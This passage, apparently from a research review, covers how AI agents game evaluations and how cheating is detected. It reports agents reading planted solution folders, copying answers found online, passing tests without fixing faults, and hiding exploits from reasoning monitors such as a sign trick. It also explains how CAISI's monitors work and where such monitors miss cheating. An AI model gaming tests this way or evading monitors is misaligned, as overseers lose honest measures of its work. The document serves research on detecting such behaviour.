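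*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) extended the method to 89 command-line tasks. Each task's solution and tests were in a folder called "admin", and the benchmark recorded whether the agent accessed them. The table shows how often this happened under five prompts. Each figure is based on 85 to 89 completed runs.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid information leaks | Do not access solutions or tests | Do not read the folder |
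|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Four of the models used the folder much less when given more specific warnings. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it 12 points more often with the general warning than with no warning, but that difference is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. The general warning is the most realistic of the five prompts, because a developer who knew the exact loophole would normally remove it.

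Roth and colleagues call these rates a lower bound because their program can't detect other exploits. But the rates are a lower bound only if every access to the folder counts as gaming. They say that a note in the folder tells agents to stay out, but the text they reproduce only describes the files. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 got an undeserved score after reading the tests, but it told the user in its final report that it had read them and offered to redo the work without them.

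A planted loophole may also differ from those that agents find on their own. A folder containing a complete solution is easy to recognise and use, while a natural exploit may take many ordinary-looking steps. A monitor that learned to spot visits to the folder could do very well on this benchmark but miss most other gaming.

Results on other benchmarks support this caution, because they show that no single rate describes how prone a model is to gaming. ImpossibleBench gives agents tests that contradict the task's specification, so any solution that passes must violate the specification. Roth and colleagues ran it on all of their models except Gemini, and the four models gamed 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, a set of programming problems with opportunities to game the tests, the same four did so at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 used the planted folder more often than the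 other three but gamed ImpossibleBench the least.

### Finding cases in real evaluations

The low cheating rates given earlier for CAISI's own tests are based on a handful of cases that its transcript monitors found. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that GPT-5 found an answer to a Cybench cybersecurity challenge online in three runs, and o3 did so in one. On 498 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice copied from newer code, and o4-mini passed the tests for five tasks without properly fixing the fault. These logs are from 2025 and earlier models, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones.

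Some of the exploits would have been hard to plan for. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to make a server unresponsive. It sent the server endless random data instead, which had the same effect and passed the automatic check.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess answers to Cybench challenges, and none succeeded. Developers should count failed attempts separately, because a monitor that flags every attempt will report far more "cheating" than a check for undeserved scores.

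According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI started with overzealous monitors that might, for example, flag any internet search. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the list of what should count as cheating. Disagreements between monitors helped them find unclear rules. Giving the monitors the intended solution made them significantly more reliable. In the final system, several monitors rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5.

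Clearer instructions for the agents also reduced false alarms. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench barred agents from using anything they had not been given, although the evaluators thought downloading the target's source code was reasonable. The new prompt allows agents to download the code but forbids them from looking up analyses of the flaw.

People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, so those reports should be reliable, but this doesn't show how much cheating the monitors missed. To estimate that, people would need to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If 0.3% of these contained cheating, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about three cases. CAISI warns that its counts describe what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

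### Comparing monitors with EST

Gemini's 93.4% accuracy in *RH-Detect* and the 74.2% precision of Akter and colleagues' detector are different measures on different cases. Comparing precision at the same share of gaming cases removes some of the difference. In *RH-Detect*, where half the cases involved gaming, Gemini's results imply a recall of about 89% and a precision of about 98%. If gaming made up 18% of cases, as in the EST study, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 90%.

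That is still not evidence that the monitor is better, because the EST study tested a different task. In School of Reward Hacks, which supplies two fifths of the *RH-Detect* cases, the prompt names the measure that the answer can exploit. A phrase such as "graded on the number of positive words" shows the monitor what to look for. In the EST study, the detector had to determine whether a judge's score depended on formatting without being told that the judge had such a weakness. The labels also came from different people and programs, which used different criteria for gaming.

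A fair comparison would apply EST and a monitor to the same training runs. Researchers could train several policies against a flawed judge on a task where a program can calculate the true score, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with explanations of access decisions. At each checkpoint, they would save the outputs and full transcripts, then apply the two methods separately and together. They would use some of the runs to set thresholds that give every detector the same false-positive rate, then compare recall on the remaining runs.

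The test cases should include honest failures and real improvements, and gaming should be as rare among them as it is in practice. Some exploits should depend on layout and others on hidden files or false claims, because each method will look better on the exploits that suit it. The researchers should also report which cases each method caught that the others missed.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, made a similar comparison using a different test from EST. They trained models on mathematics and coding tasks with planted loopholes, such as the correct answer disguised as a problem number. They then cut each response's reasoning short at several points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the reward. A model that copies the answer can earn the reward almost at once, without most of the reasoning usually needed to solve the problem. The test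 flags a response if early answers earn more on average than they did before training.

To label the responses, the researchers gave the model a wrong hint and checked whether it then failed. On mathematics responses from a model with 3 billion parameters, the test reached an F1 close to 1, compared with about 0.7 for a monitor that read the reasoning. On code, the test scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. In another experiment, the reward function accepted any negative number. The model worked through the problem normally and put a minus sign in front of its answer, which the monitor often missed.

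This shows that a test based on scores can beat a monitor when the written reasoning hides the exploit. But the monitors were Qwen2.5 models, older than those in *RH-Detect*, and the loopholes suited the test because they made it easy to answer early. An agent that spends hours finding a way into the grader may need all of its reasoning to earn the reward, so it would look honest when the test cut that reasoning short.
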